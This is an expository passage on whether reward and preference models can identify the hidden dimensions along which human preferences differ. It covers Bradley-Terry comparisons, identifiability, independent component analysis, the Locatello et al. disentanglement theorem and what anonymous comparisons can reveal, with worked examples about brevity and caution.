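# Can Unsupervised Models Reliably Identify the Latent Dimensions of Human Preference?

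## What would it mean to identify a dimension of preference?

A latent dimension of preference is a hidden quantity, such as how much a person values brevity or caution, that researchers infer from people's choices and use to explain why those choices differ. The idea comes up in work on large language models because developers tune these models on human judgements. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the model towards answers like the one picked. People pick differently, and many methods now fit hidden factors to those differences. Sometimes the choices determine the factors, but in other cases infinitely many sets of factors fit the choices equally well, and a label such as "values brevity" may then reflect the method more than the people.

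*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the usual training procedure from a statistical perspective. Developers first collect comparisons, which are records of someone choosing one response over another. They use these to train a reward model, which scores responses so that preferred ones score higher. The reward model is often a language model that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. From here on, "user" means anyone whose preferences a model describes, including paid annotators.

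### Four users and one formula

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev compare answers that differ in only two respects. Each answer is either short or long, and either cautious (it hedges and suggests asking a doctor) or direct. Each user has one weight for brevity and another for caution. A user's score for an answer is the sum of the brevity weight if the answer is short and the caution weight if it is cautious. Ana's weights are 2 for brevity and 1 for caution, so her score is 2 for a short direct answer and 1 for a long cautious one.

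Scores turn into choices through the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

For Ana, d = 2 − 1 = 1, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. She picks the short direct answer roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give one half. The same sum for the other three users gives this:

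| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on caution | Chance of picking "short, direct" over "long, cautious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Ben | 2 | −1 | 95% |
| Chloe | −1 | 2 | 5% |
| Dev | −1 | −2 | 73% |

Ana and Dev have opposite tastes in both respects, and yet on this pair they behave identically. That coincidence matters further on.

The formula is an assumption about people, and it can be false. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) find that when no true scores exist, the usual fitting procedure recovers the nearest Bradley–Terry approximation to the real choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

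### Ways answers differ and ways people differ

Suppose we fit one reward model to all four users' pooled comparisons. Given a cautious and a direct answer of equal length, Ana picks the cautious one 73% of the time, Ben 27%, Chloe 88% and Dev 12%, which averages to 50%. The shared model scores the two answers alike, although none of the users is indifferent. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same case with a formal and a casual answer, where the conflicting signals cancel and the resulting score suits neither user.

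A response factor is a way in which responses differ, and a user factor is a way in which people differ in how they value responses. Length and caution are both in this example, but a response factor need not be a user factor. Suppose some answers also contain spelling mistakes, which all four users dislike equally. Spelling would then be a response factor and an excellent predictor of choices, but we would learn nothing from it about how Ana differs from Dev.

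A model can find response factors without finding user factors because response factors are present in the text, whether or not anyone chooses between the responses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows this unusually clearly by working in stages. It first turns each pair of responses into a vector, the difference between numerical summaries of the two texts. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on these vectors, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few active features from a learned list (here 32 features, about four of them active for any pair). This stage uses no choices or user identities, and it yields features such as "uses emojis". A regression then uses the choices to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being chosen.

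Differences between people enter the analysis only after that. For this stage, Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries, collected with annotator identifiers by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They let the effect of each feature vary by annotator and measured the spread. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. It lowered the predicted win rate by 48 percentage points overall, but its effect had a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Finding this user factor required the annotator identifiers.

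Other work does not separate the stages. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, take about 550,000 comparisons, subtract the vector of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, and compute the directions along which these differences vary most. They describe the result as a set of diverse human preferences, and some directions correspond to recognisable qualities. One direction picks the preferred answer in 96% of test cases about humour, against 69% for an ordinary reward model. But the directions are response factors, because the computation never uses the identity of the person choosing, and a GPT model rather than a person labelled part of the data. User differences enter later, when a new user's own comparisons set the weight on each direction.

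### What the data can fix

A quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, the distribution of the observed data determines it up to a stated ambiguity. The distribution is everything an analyst would know after infinitely many observations of the same kind. The ambiguity is the set of changes to a model's hidden parts that leave its predictions unchanged.

The simplest ambiguity is that comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. This is harmless for ranking, because the order doesn't change either. More flexible models have more ambiguities of this kind. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a spread as well as an average score, and multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number also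 leaves every choice probability unchanged.

It is less harmless to replace brevity and caution with two new qualities, guardedness (brevity plus caution) and bluntness (brevity minus caution). Ana's score was 2 × brevity + 1 × caution, which equals 1.5 × guardedness + 0.5 × bluntness. Ben's weights become 0.5 and 1.5, Chloe's 0.5 and −1.5, and Dev's −1.5 and 0.5. Every answer's scores and every probability stay the same. One analyst could therefore report that people differ in their taste for brevity and caution, and another that they differ in their taste for guardedness and bluntness, and no record of choices could be evidence for one report over the other.

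The same ambiguity arises in low-rank reward models, which describe all users with one shared set of scoring functions and give each user a set of weights on them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows that when those weights can take any sign, the functions can be mixed in any invertible way and the weights adjusted to compensate, without changing any prediction. The mixing preserves the space that the functions span and each user's total scores. Researchers often accept this much ambiguity openly. For example, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) treats two learned representations as equivalent whenever a linear transformation turns one into the other, and requires only that the data determine the correct class of equivalent representations.

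More data cannot fix a failure of identifiability, because the rival descriptions assign the same probability to every possible dataset. Suppose every comparison shown to Ana and Dev sets a short direct answer against a long cautious one. Their choices then depend only on the brevity weight minus the caution weight, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for Ana and −1 − (−2) = 1 for Dev. A million such comparisons would give a very precise estimate of this difference but would not distinguish the two users. They would start to separate after a handful of comparisons between a short cautious answer and a short direct one. Liu and colleagues make the general point that comparisons can identify only those directions of a reward model that affect differences in reward.

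Real datasets have this defect. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they varied widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values. They then drew sets of four answers from each of 21 language models in the standard way. On average, only 15% of the sets contained any answer with traditional values. If the answers in a set don't differ on this dimension, people's choices among them can't reveal a preference on it, however many people choose. When the researchers prompted the models to write four answers together with diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

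Too little data and poor optimisation can both look like a failure of identifiability. With too little data, the estimates are unstable but would converge on the right values as comparisons accumulate. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the speed of convergence to how decisive the preferences are and how well the comparisons link the responses to one another. With a poor optimiser, the data determine an answer but training stops short of it. When Eldagla and colleagues tuned their method, changing only the random starting point moved validation accuracy by about 0.03, while the settings they wanted to compare differed by about 0.001. A useful sign of poor optimisation is that runs fit the data unequally well, whereas under a failure of identifiability two runs can fit equally well and still return different factors.

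### Four claims

"The model has found the dimensions of preference" can mean at least four things, each harder to establish than the one before.

1. The model predicts choices. On comparisons outside its training data, it picks the winner more often than chance or than some earlier model.
2. The model predicts each user's choices better than a shared model does.
3. The model finds the space in which users differ. In the example this is the plane of brevity and caution, with spelling left out.
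4. The model finds the individual axes within that space, and they correspond to real traits: brevity and caution, say, rather than guardedness and bluntness.

A model can predict people's choices without identifying the dimensions of their preferences. On Community Alignment, the method of Eldagla and colleagues beat an off-the-shelf reward model by about three percentage points. Deleting everything it had learned about individual users changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so knowing whose choices they were gave no measurable gain. Even a model that does gain from information about individual users can miss a dimension. One that only separated Ana and Ben, who like short answers, from Chloe and Dev, who do not, would predict better than a shared model without identifying caution. Eldagla and colleagues also tested artificial users with known, conflicting tastes. A direction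 fitted to each user predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. But across their tests of whether the method could recover users' true directions, it matched only about half of the users to their own direction rather than someone else's.

Even perfect agreement between training runs is weak evidence that the axes a model finds are real traits. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers had tended to treat as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the model gives the same result up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if that result matches the hidden factors that generated the data. Principal component analysis, which Luo and colleagues used to find their directions, can have the first property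 without the second. It returns the same perpendicular axes every time, ordered by variance, whether or not people's tastes vary along perpendicular lines. Showing that an axis is a trait requires either assumptions strong enough to rule out the alternatives or evidence about the users beyond the data used to fit the model.

### What "unsupervised" means here

In machine learning, "unsupervised" usually describes learning from data without labels. Preference data do have labels, since each comparison records which response won, but the factors and the types of user are unlabelled. No label marks brevity as a dimension, records Ana's score of 2 on it, or assigns Ben and Chloe to different types. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier personalisation methods often relied on dimensions chosen in advance, such as demographics or personality traits. To avoid this, it learns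 its shared scoring functions and each user's weights from the comparisons alone. It still needs identifiers to show which comparisons came from the same person, but these don't describe the person's tastes.

People's choices supervise a preference model's total score but not how that score divides into parts. This makes preference models similar to fully unsupervised ones, which cannot recover the true factors without further assumptions, according to a well-known theorem on disentangled representations.

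### Who needs the axes

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on averaged preferences serves a user who does not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the averaged model becomes direct and fails the minority. A developer who accepts this and wants only to predict what Ana will pick can ignore which dimensions the model uses, because every mixture of them predicts equally well. The choice of dimensions matters when someone wants to adjust one and leave the others alone. Movva and colleagues propose personalising style while keeping politics fixed. Adjusting only the paragraphs-or-lists feature improved their predictions for individual annotators by up to 1.1%. If a chatbot's "caution" control actually adjusts guardedness, which combines caution with brevity,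 a worried user who turns it up will get shorter answers as well.

Descriptions of disagreement depend even more directly on identification, because saying that people differ over caution is a claim about the people themselves. The 50% split between cautious and direct answers came from four users with firm and opposite tastes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the same split could come from people who waver between the two, or from people who see no difference and choose only because they have to answer. When the comparisons are anonymous, so that one person's choices can't be linked to each other, no statistical test can tell these populations apart. Yet the first calls for personalisation, the second for averaging out the noise, and the third for a better question.

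## Why is statistical independence not enough to recover hidden factors?

Guardedness and bluntness described the four users exactly as well as brevity and caution did. A natural way to choose between such descriptions is to require that the factors be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. If people's taste for brevity does not predict their taste for caution, but their taste for guardedness helps predict their taste for bluntness, then brevity and caution look like the real dimensions. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this idea to recover hidden sources from observed mixtures of them, and it works when the mixing is linear and the sources do not follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the mixing can take any form, independence is not enough to identify the true factors. The same limit applies to the neural networks that researchers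 once hoped would discover hidden factors on their own.

### Linear mixtures

Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices:

x = As

Here s holds the sources (the voices), x holds the recordings, and the mixing matrix A holds the weights. We observe only x and want to recover both s and A.

The equation has some built-in ambiguity, which *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) specifies exactly. We can reorder the sources, shift one by a constant, or multiply one by any non-zero number and divide its column of A by the same number. These changes do little harm. Flipping the sign of a brevity factor makes it a length factor, and the order of the factors does not matter.

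*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) gives an example with two independent sources that are uniform, meaning that every value in a fixed range is equally likely. Plotted against each other, the sources fill a square. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of the mixing matrix A, so in this case we could work out the mixing from the plot. A more general method starts by "whitening" the data, which means transforming them linearly so that the variables are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but a tilted one. It cannot determine the angle of the tilt, because whitened variables stay uncorrelated under any further rotation.

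Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Across the four users, the brevity and caution weights have zero correlation but are not independent, because the two users with a brevity weight of 2 have caution weights of 1 and −1, while the other two users have caution weights of 2 and −2.

This extra strength can fix the angle because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables themselves. We can therefore look for the directions in which the data are least normal. One measure of distance from normality is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. For independent sources with variance one, and weights whose squares add up to one, Forré derives

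kurtosis of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ = w₁⁴ × kurtosis of s₁ + w₂⁴ × kurtosis of s₂

With two uniform sources, a direction that matches one source has weights 1 and 0 and a kurtosis of −1.2. Halfway between the sources, both weights are about 0.71 and their fourth powers are 0.25 each, so the kurtosis is only −0.6. Rotating the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible therefore recovers the sources.

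With two normal sources the kurtosis is zero at every angle, and no cleverer measure would help. The joint density of two independent standard normal variables is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud of points is round, so it looks the same after any rotation. Statisticians had met this problem decades earlier in factor analysis, under the name of factor rotation. A single normal source does no damage, since there is no other normal source to confuse it with. With two or more, we can still recover the non-normal sources, but the normal ones stay mixed with each other.

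*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a short proof that the normal distribution is the only obstacle. Suppose some rotation of the sources also produces independent variables. The logarithm of the joint density is then a sum of one-variable functions in both sets of axes, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal in both. If the diagonal entries all differ, only rotations that reorder the axes or flip their signs keep the matrix diagonal. For non-normal sources, the second derivatives vary, and we can find a point where the entries differ. For standard normal sources, all the diagonal entries equal the same constant everywhere, so every rotation keeps the matrix diagonal.

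If people's tastes for brevity and caution are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, then rotating these two axes by 45 degrees gives another pair of independent, normally distributed tastes. We could call them guardedness (brief and cautious) and bluntness (brief and incautious). Since both pairs are independent, we can't use independence to tell which is the original. We could if tastes for brevity and caution were uniformly distributed, because guardedness and bluntness would then depend on each other.

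### Nonlinear mixtures

Hidden factors may not combine by simple addition. The general problem replaces the matrix with an arbitrary smooth and invertible function, x = f(s). In 1952, the mathematician Georges Darmois found a construction showing that independence alone cannot recover the factors in this general case.

Suppose we measure the length of each answer and the amount of hedging in it. Longer answers contain more hedging, so the two measurements are dependent. Now replace the amount of hedging with a percentile: the share of answers *of the same length* that hedge less. Among 100-word answers these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, and among 500-word answers they do the same. Knowing an answer's length therefore gives no information about its percentile. In symbols, the new variable is

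z = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

and it is independent of X₁ whatever the original relationship between X₁ and X₂.

So length and the hedging percentile are independent components of the data. But we could also have started from an arbitrary combination of length and hedging, computed percentiles among answers with the same value of that combination, and ended with a different pair of independent components. Almost anything we can compute from the data could serve as a "source". We can't rule out false sources by the shape of their distributions either, because we can stretch each one separately until its distribution matches that of a true source. Non-normality, which made it possible to recover the sources in the linear case, therefore doesn't help here.

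*Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) extended the construction to any number of variables and proved that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. The procedure takes the variables one at a time. It converts the first to a percentile, the second to a percentile given the first, the third to a percentile given the first two, and so on. The resulting variables are independent and uniformly distributed. If we first apply a linear transformation to the data, we generally get another set of independent variables, and no simple transformation converts one set into the other.

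The 2001 textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues explains, by counting unknowns, why independence can identify the sources in a linear mixture but not in a general nonlinear one. Close to any one point, a smooth nonlinear mixture is approximately linear, with its own mixing matrix. For two sources, ignoring scale, independence leaves one number undetermined at that point, in effect an angle. A linear mixture has the same matrix everywhere, so a second point supplies the missing equation, whereas in a nonlinear mixture the matrix changes and the second point adds another unknown angle.

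The construction assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues describes how time series or an observed auxiliary variable can make the sources identifiable again. The construction also needs as many observed variables as hidden ones. Images have far more pixels than factors, but *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) still obtains a rival solution in that case by applying the construction to a rotated version of the hidden factors.

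### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

In the 2010s, machine-learning researchers took up the same problem as the search for disentangled representations, in which each coordinate corresponds to one underlying factor, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes the numbers towards a fixed distribution, the prior, which is usually a set of independent normal variables. With this prior, the model has the rotation problem of linear ICA as well as the nonlinear one.

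Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no such method can succeed in general. Their theorem concerns d > 1 hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that are independent and continuous, so that their joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, with two properties:

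- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j. A change in any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones.
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u. The new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones.

Given such an f, for any decoder that generates data from z, there is a second decoder that first undoes f and then applies the original. When applied to the new factors, the second decoder generates the same data with the same probabilities. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot distinguish the old factors from the new ones. If its coordinates line up with one set, they thoroughly mix the other. The later summary *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with learning from labels, where even simple methods converge on the right answer as data accumulate.

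The proof constructs f in four steps.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile. The factors are now independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value with that percentile in a standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent standard normals.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. This mixes every factor into every other, but the cloud is round, so the result is again a set of independent standard normals.
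4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 act on each coordinate separately, so only the rotation in step 3 mixes them. Because the factors are converted to normal variables first, the rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged, even when the original factors were not normal. Infinitely many rotation matrices would work in step 3, and each gives a different f.

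### Two sets of factors for the same answers

Take answers with two hidden qualities, brevity b and caution c, each independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We observe two measurements:

word count = 300 − 200b + 100c

hedging score = 4 − 2b + 8c

The factors are already percentiles, so step 1 changes nothing. For step 3, use the matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8), which comes from the recipe in the proof. Here are four answers:

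| True brevity and caution | As normal values | After the matrix | New factors | Word count and hedging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 250, 7.0 |
| 0.84, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.79, 0.27 | 182, 6.3 |
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | −0.6, −0.8 | 0.27, 0.21 | 284, 9.7 |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 1, 1 | 0.2, −1.4 | 0.58, 0.08 | 216, 9.0 |

Only brevity differs between the first answer and the second, but both new factors change. We can generate the data from the new factors by converting them to normal values, multiplying by the same matrix again (it is its own inverse), converting back to percentiles and applying the two formulas. For the pair (0.79, 0.27), this gives the correct 182 words and hedging score of 6.3.

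The two versions match in how often answers occur, as well as in the individual answers. In the original version, a quarter of answers are above the median on both factors. In the new version, the same condition picks out a right-angled wedge of a round cloud, which also contains a quarter of the answers. Any other region would match too, because the new factors are also independent and uniform. Drawing the new factors at random and applying the second decoder would therefore produce the same distribution of answers.

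As this example shows, the theorem leaves open the possibility of recovering the factors under stronger assumptions. The original formulas are linear and the factors are uniform, so anyone with grounds to assume linear mixing could use ordinary ICA to recover brevity and caution. That assumption would rule out the second decoder, which is curved. The theorem is about arbitrary generative models, where no such assumption is available. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that a method needs an inductive bias, an assumption that favours some of the equally good solutions over others, and that the bias has to suit the data. Restrictions on the mixing are one candidate. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) proves that one such restriction can distinguish the true mixing from a large class of rivals,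 including those of Darmois.

The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent (a factorised prior). Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one. The 2023 review treats the theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. The theorem added an explicit pair of factor sets, each completely entangled with the other, expressed in the terms that disentanglement researchers used.

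### Scoring recovery

The popular methods may have had the right biases without anyone stating them. To find out, researchers need data with known true factors and a score for how well a method recovers them. They use several scores because they have no agreed definition of disentanglement. Most rely on predictive accuracy or on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

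| Score | How researchers compute it |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Hold one true factor fixed while the others vary. Train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from how much each coordinate changes. |
| FactorVAE | Use the same set-up, but guess the fixed factor from the one coordinate that varies least. |
| Mutual information gap | For each factor, find the two coordinates that share most information with it. Take the difference, as a share of the factor's entropy. |
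| SAP | For each factor, take the gap in prediction error between the two coordinates that predict it best. |
| DCI disentanglement | Predict the factors from all the coordinates. Measure how far each coordinate's importance is concentrated on one factor. |
| Modularity | For each coordinate, compare the information it shares with its main factor and with all the others. |
| Mean correlation coefficient | Correlate every factor with every coordinate, ignoring signs. Pair them off one to one so that the total is as high as possible, and average over the pairs. |

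These scores measure different properties. Suppose a model stores brevity in two identical coordinates. Modularity can still be perfect, because each coordinate depends on a single factor. But the mutual information gap for brevity is zero, because the best and second-best coordinates are equally informative. When Locatello and colleagues compared the first six scores across their models, all except modularity were generally correlated, though the strength of the correlation depended on the data set.

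Work on nonlinear ICA mostly measures recovery with the mean correlation coefficient, where a value of 1 means recovery up to order, sign and scale. Researchers often substitute rank correlations, because in the nonlinear case each factor can be recovered only up to some stretching of its scale. In the example above, the new factors score 0.79 even though each depends on both brevity and caution, because each true factor has a correlation of 0.79 with one new factor and 0.58 with the other. For two independent normal factors, even the worst possible rotation scores 0.71, so a score of 0.8 on two factors indicates much poorer recovery than it appears to.

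Computing any of the seven scores requires knowing the true factors. These are known for synthetic images, but nobody has a list of the true dimensions along which people's preferences vary.

### Twelve thousand models

In the same 2019 work, Locatello and colleagues ran the large experiment, training more than 12,000 models with the same network architecture. They used six leading methods, all variational autoencoders with an added term meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained each method at six strengths of that term, with 50 random seeds for each strength, on seven sets of images with known factors.

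On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which should not matter. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

The added terms largely achieved their immediate purpose. Many of them penalise dependence between coordinates, and coordinates sampled from the encoder's output were less correlated when the terms' strength was higher. In practice, though, people use the average of that output as the representation, and with most of the methods the coordinates of the average became more correlated as the strength increased. Higher recovery scores also did not reliably allow a classifier to learn from fewer examples.

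Such wide variation is a problem because the good runs are hard to pick out without labels. None of the obvious measures available from training, such as how accurately the model rebuilds its images, consistently tracked the recovery scores. We would expect this from the theorem.

The researchers also tried choosing settings on one data set, where labels exist, and using them on another. They counted how often the chosen settings did at least as well as a model picked at random, where a useless rule would succeed about half the time. The rule succeeded 80.7% of the time when the score and data set stayed the same and only the random seed changed. It succeeded 59.3% of the time with the same score on a different data set, which is the realistic case, and 54.9% when the score changed too. In their commentary, the researchers mention one alternative that needs no labels, a 2019 heuristic based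 on stability, but stable axes are not necessarily the true ones.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, increased the totals to more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven scores, and reached the same conclusions. It also found that the scores differ systematically on which models count as disentangled.

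The experiment covered only six methods from the late 2010s, all using convolutional networks on mostly synthetic images. It isn't strictly a test of the theorem, which requires continuous factors, because the factors in these images took discrete values. But the conditions favored the methods in one respect, since the true factors were independent, as the methods assumed. The methods still failed to recover them reliably.

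### From images to preferences

Anyone applying the theorem to preference models has to account for two kinds of information that it leaves out. First, preference data are labeled with the responses each person saw, so a model only has to give the probability of each choice between them, not explain where the responses came from. Second, the data include repeated choices by the same person. Ana's 200 comparisons all reflect the same two weights, whereas the theorem assumes a fresh draw of hidden factors for every observation.

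Repeated choices by the same user do not by themselves rule out using the theorem. We can treat Ana's entire record of choices, together with the pairs she saw, as one observation. Each user is then one independent draw with their own hidden tastes, and the theorem applies to users rather than to comparisons. This works only if the model and the data meet three conditions.

The model must treat user factors as continuous and independent. Many models do this by giving the factors a normal prior, but a model that sorts people into a few types does not.

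The model must also be flexible enough to compensate for the change of factors. A large enough neural network that scores a response using the user's factors can undo f internally and give every user the same scores as before. A low-rank reward model is less flexible because its score is a sum weighted by the user's factors. Most choices of f would make that score a nonlinear function of the new factors, which the model cannot represent. Only linear changes remain possible, and these include every rotation if the weights are independent standard normals.

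Finally, the analyst must know nothing else about the users. Each user's country, for example, might act as an auxiliary variable and rule out some of the rival descriptions.

Where these conditions hold, we can work out Ana's score for every response, up to an added constant, if she makes enough varied comparisons. With enough users, we can also learn how such scores are distributed across the population. This is more than an image model learns about its factors, but it still doesn't tell us how to divide the scores into dimensions.

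The weighted-sum model is again a linear ICA problem, with each user's scores as the observed mixtures and their tastes as the sources. If tastes were independent and not normally distributed, we could recover the dimensions up to order and scale. But people's tastes may not be independent. Someone who likes cautious answers may put up with longer ones, because caveats take up space. In a population like that, ICA would search for the axes closest to being independent, which need not be brevity and caution.

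## What do anonymous comparisons reveal about how people differ?

An analyst has to know which choices are Ana's to work out her score for every response. In anonymous data, nobody can link one person's choices to each other, so the most an analyst can learn about two answers to a prompt is the share of people who choose each one. Pukdee and colleagues call the full set of these shares the conditional preference distribution, and treat it as the basic information in comparison data, regardless of how the choices came about. Differences between people show up in anonymous data only if they change those shares, and some very large differences do not.

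### Opposite tastes cancel

Suppose half of a population has Ana's weights, 2 for brevity and 1 for caution, and the other half has the opposite weights, −2 and −1. Given a short direct answer and a long cautious one, Ana's half picks the short one 73% of the time and the other half picks it 27% of the time, which averages to 50%. Given a short cautious answer and a long direct one, Ana's half picks the short one 95% of the time and the other half picks it 5% of the time, which also averages to 50%.

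Opposite preferences can cancel out in anonymous comparisons. In a logistic model, a user with a list of weights β who scores one answer d points above another chooses it with probability σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. A user with weights −β scores it d points below the other and chooses it with probability σ(−d), which equals 1 − σ(d). A population split evenly between β and −β therefore gives 50% on every comparison. The result is the same if everyone is indifferent, with all weights zero, or if half the population strongly likes humour, the other half dislikes it equally strongly, and nobody cares about brevity or caution. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this cancellation to prove that one binary choice per person cannot identify the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely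 many people. They consider this setting close to real data collection.

The split need not be even. If 60% of people have Ana's weights and 40% have the opposite, the share who choose an answer that Ana scores d points higher is

0.6 σ(d) + 0.4 σ(−d) = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(d)

In another population, 20% have Ana's weights and 80% are indifferent. The share is 0.2 σ(d) + 0.8 × 0.5, the same as in the divided population. A developer who made every answer short and cautious would displease 40% of the divided population and nobody in the mostly indifferent one, but could not tell from any number of anonymous comparisons which population they were serving.

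### Everything one result could mean

These examples assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model. Saravanan and colleagues drop that assumption and work out, for a single comparison, every kind of population that could have produced a given result. They allow three reactions: a person may prefer the first answer (+1), prefer the second (−1), or have no strict preference (0), which covers ties, refusals and answers that the person finds impossible to compare. The same person may react differently on different occasions. Two numbers describe each person: a is the probability of having no preference, and m is the probability of preferring the first answer minus the probability of preferring the second. Three numbers then describe the population:

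- Average preference, μ, is the mean of m.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between people. It is zero if everyone has the same m, however much each person wavers.
- Non-binary mass, α, is the mean of a.

Most preference data come from forced choices, where "no preference" is not an option. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference then toss a fair coin. A person picks the first answer with probability (1 − a + m)/2 from real preference plus a/2 from the coin. These add up to (1 + m)/2, which does not depend on a. Across the population, the share choosing the first answer is (1 + μ)/2, which determines μ but only limits the possible values of τ and α.

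The limits follow from two facts. Someone who has no preference with probability a has only 1 − a left for the other two reactions, so |m| ≤ 1 − a, and averaging this over people gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Also, m² ≤ |m| because m lies between −1 and 1, so m² ≤ 1 − a as well. The average of m² is τ + μ², which gives the second limit:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Every combination of non-negative τ and α within these limits is possible. For a given μ and α, τ is 0 when everyone is identical. It is largest when the population consists of three groups: people who always prefer the first answer, people who always prefer the second, and people who never have a preference. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value in between.

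When a comparison splits 50–50, μ = 0 and the limits reduce to τ ≤ 1 − α. On a graph of τ against α, the allowed values form a triangle whose corners are the three earlier explanations of an even split: wavering (τ = 0, α = 0), firm and opposite tastes (τ = 1, α = 0) and no preferences (τ = 0, α = 1). Ana's half and its opposite fall on the edge where α = 0, because the Bradley–Terry model has no third reaction. τ is 0.21 for the pair on which the two halves split 73 to 27 in opposite directions, and 0.82 for the pair on which they split 95 to 5.

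A clear majority leaves almost as much room. If 70% choose the first answer, then μ = 0.4, α can be anything up to 0.6, and τ can be anything up to 0.84 − α. Four populations mark the corners of this region:

| Population | τ | α | Same person gives two different answers | Would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the first answer on 70% of occasions and the second on 30% | 0 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
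| 70% of people always prefer the first answer and 30% always prefer the second | 0.84 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 40% of people always prefer the first answer and 60% never have a preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 30% | 60% |
| Everyone prefers the first answer on 40% of occasions and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.6 | 42% | 60% |

Only one of the four contains a minority who consistently want the second answer.

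### Asking twice and allowing abstention

The last two columns of the table show how to tell these populations apart. Suppose each person makes the same comparison twice, with each choice coded as +1 or −1. If the two choices are independent given who the person is, the average of their product is the average of m², or τ + μ². Anonymous choices already determine μ, so subtracting μ² from that average gives τ.

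This amounts to comparing two rates of disagreement. Two people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, which is 42% for all four populations. One person's two answers differ with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, so the gap between the rates is τ/2. In the population with a firm 30% minority, people never contradict themselves, so the gap is 42 percentage points and τ is 0.84. In a population of waverers, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, so τ is zero.

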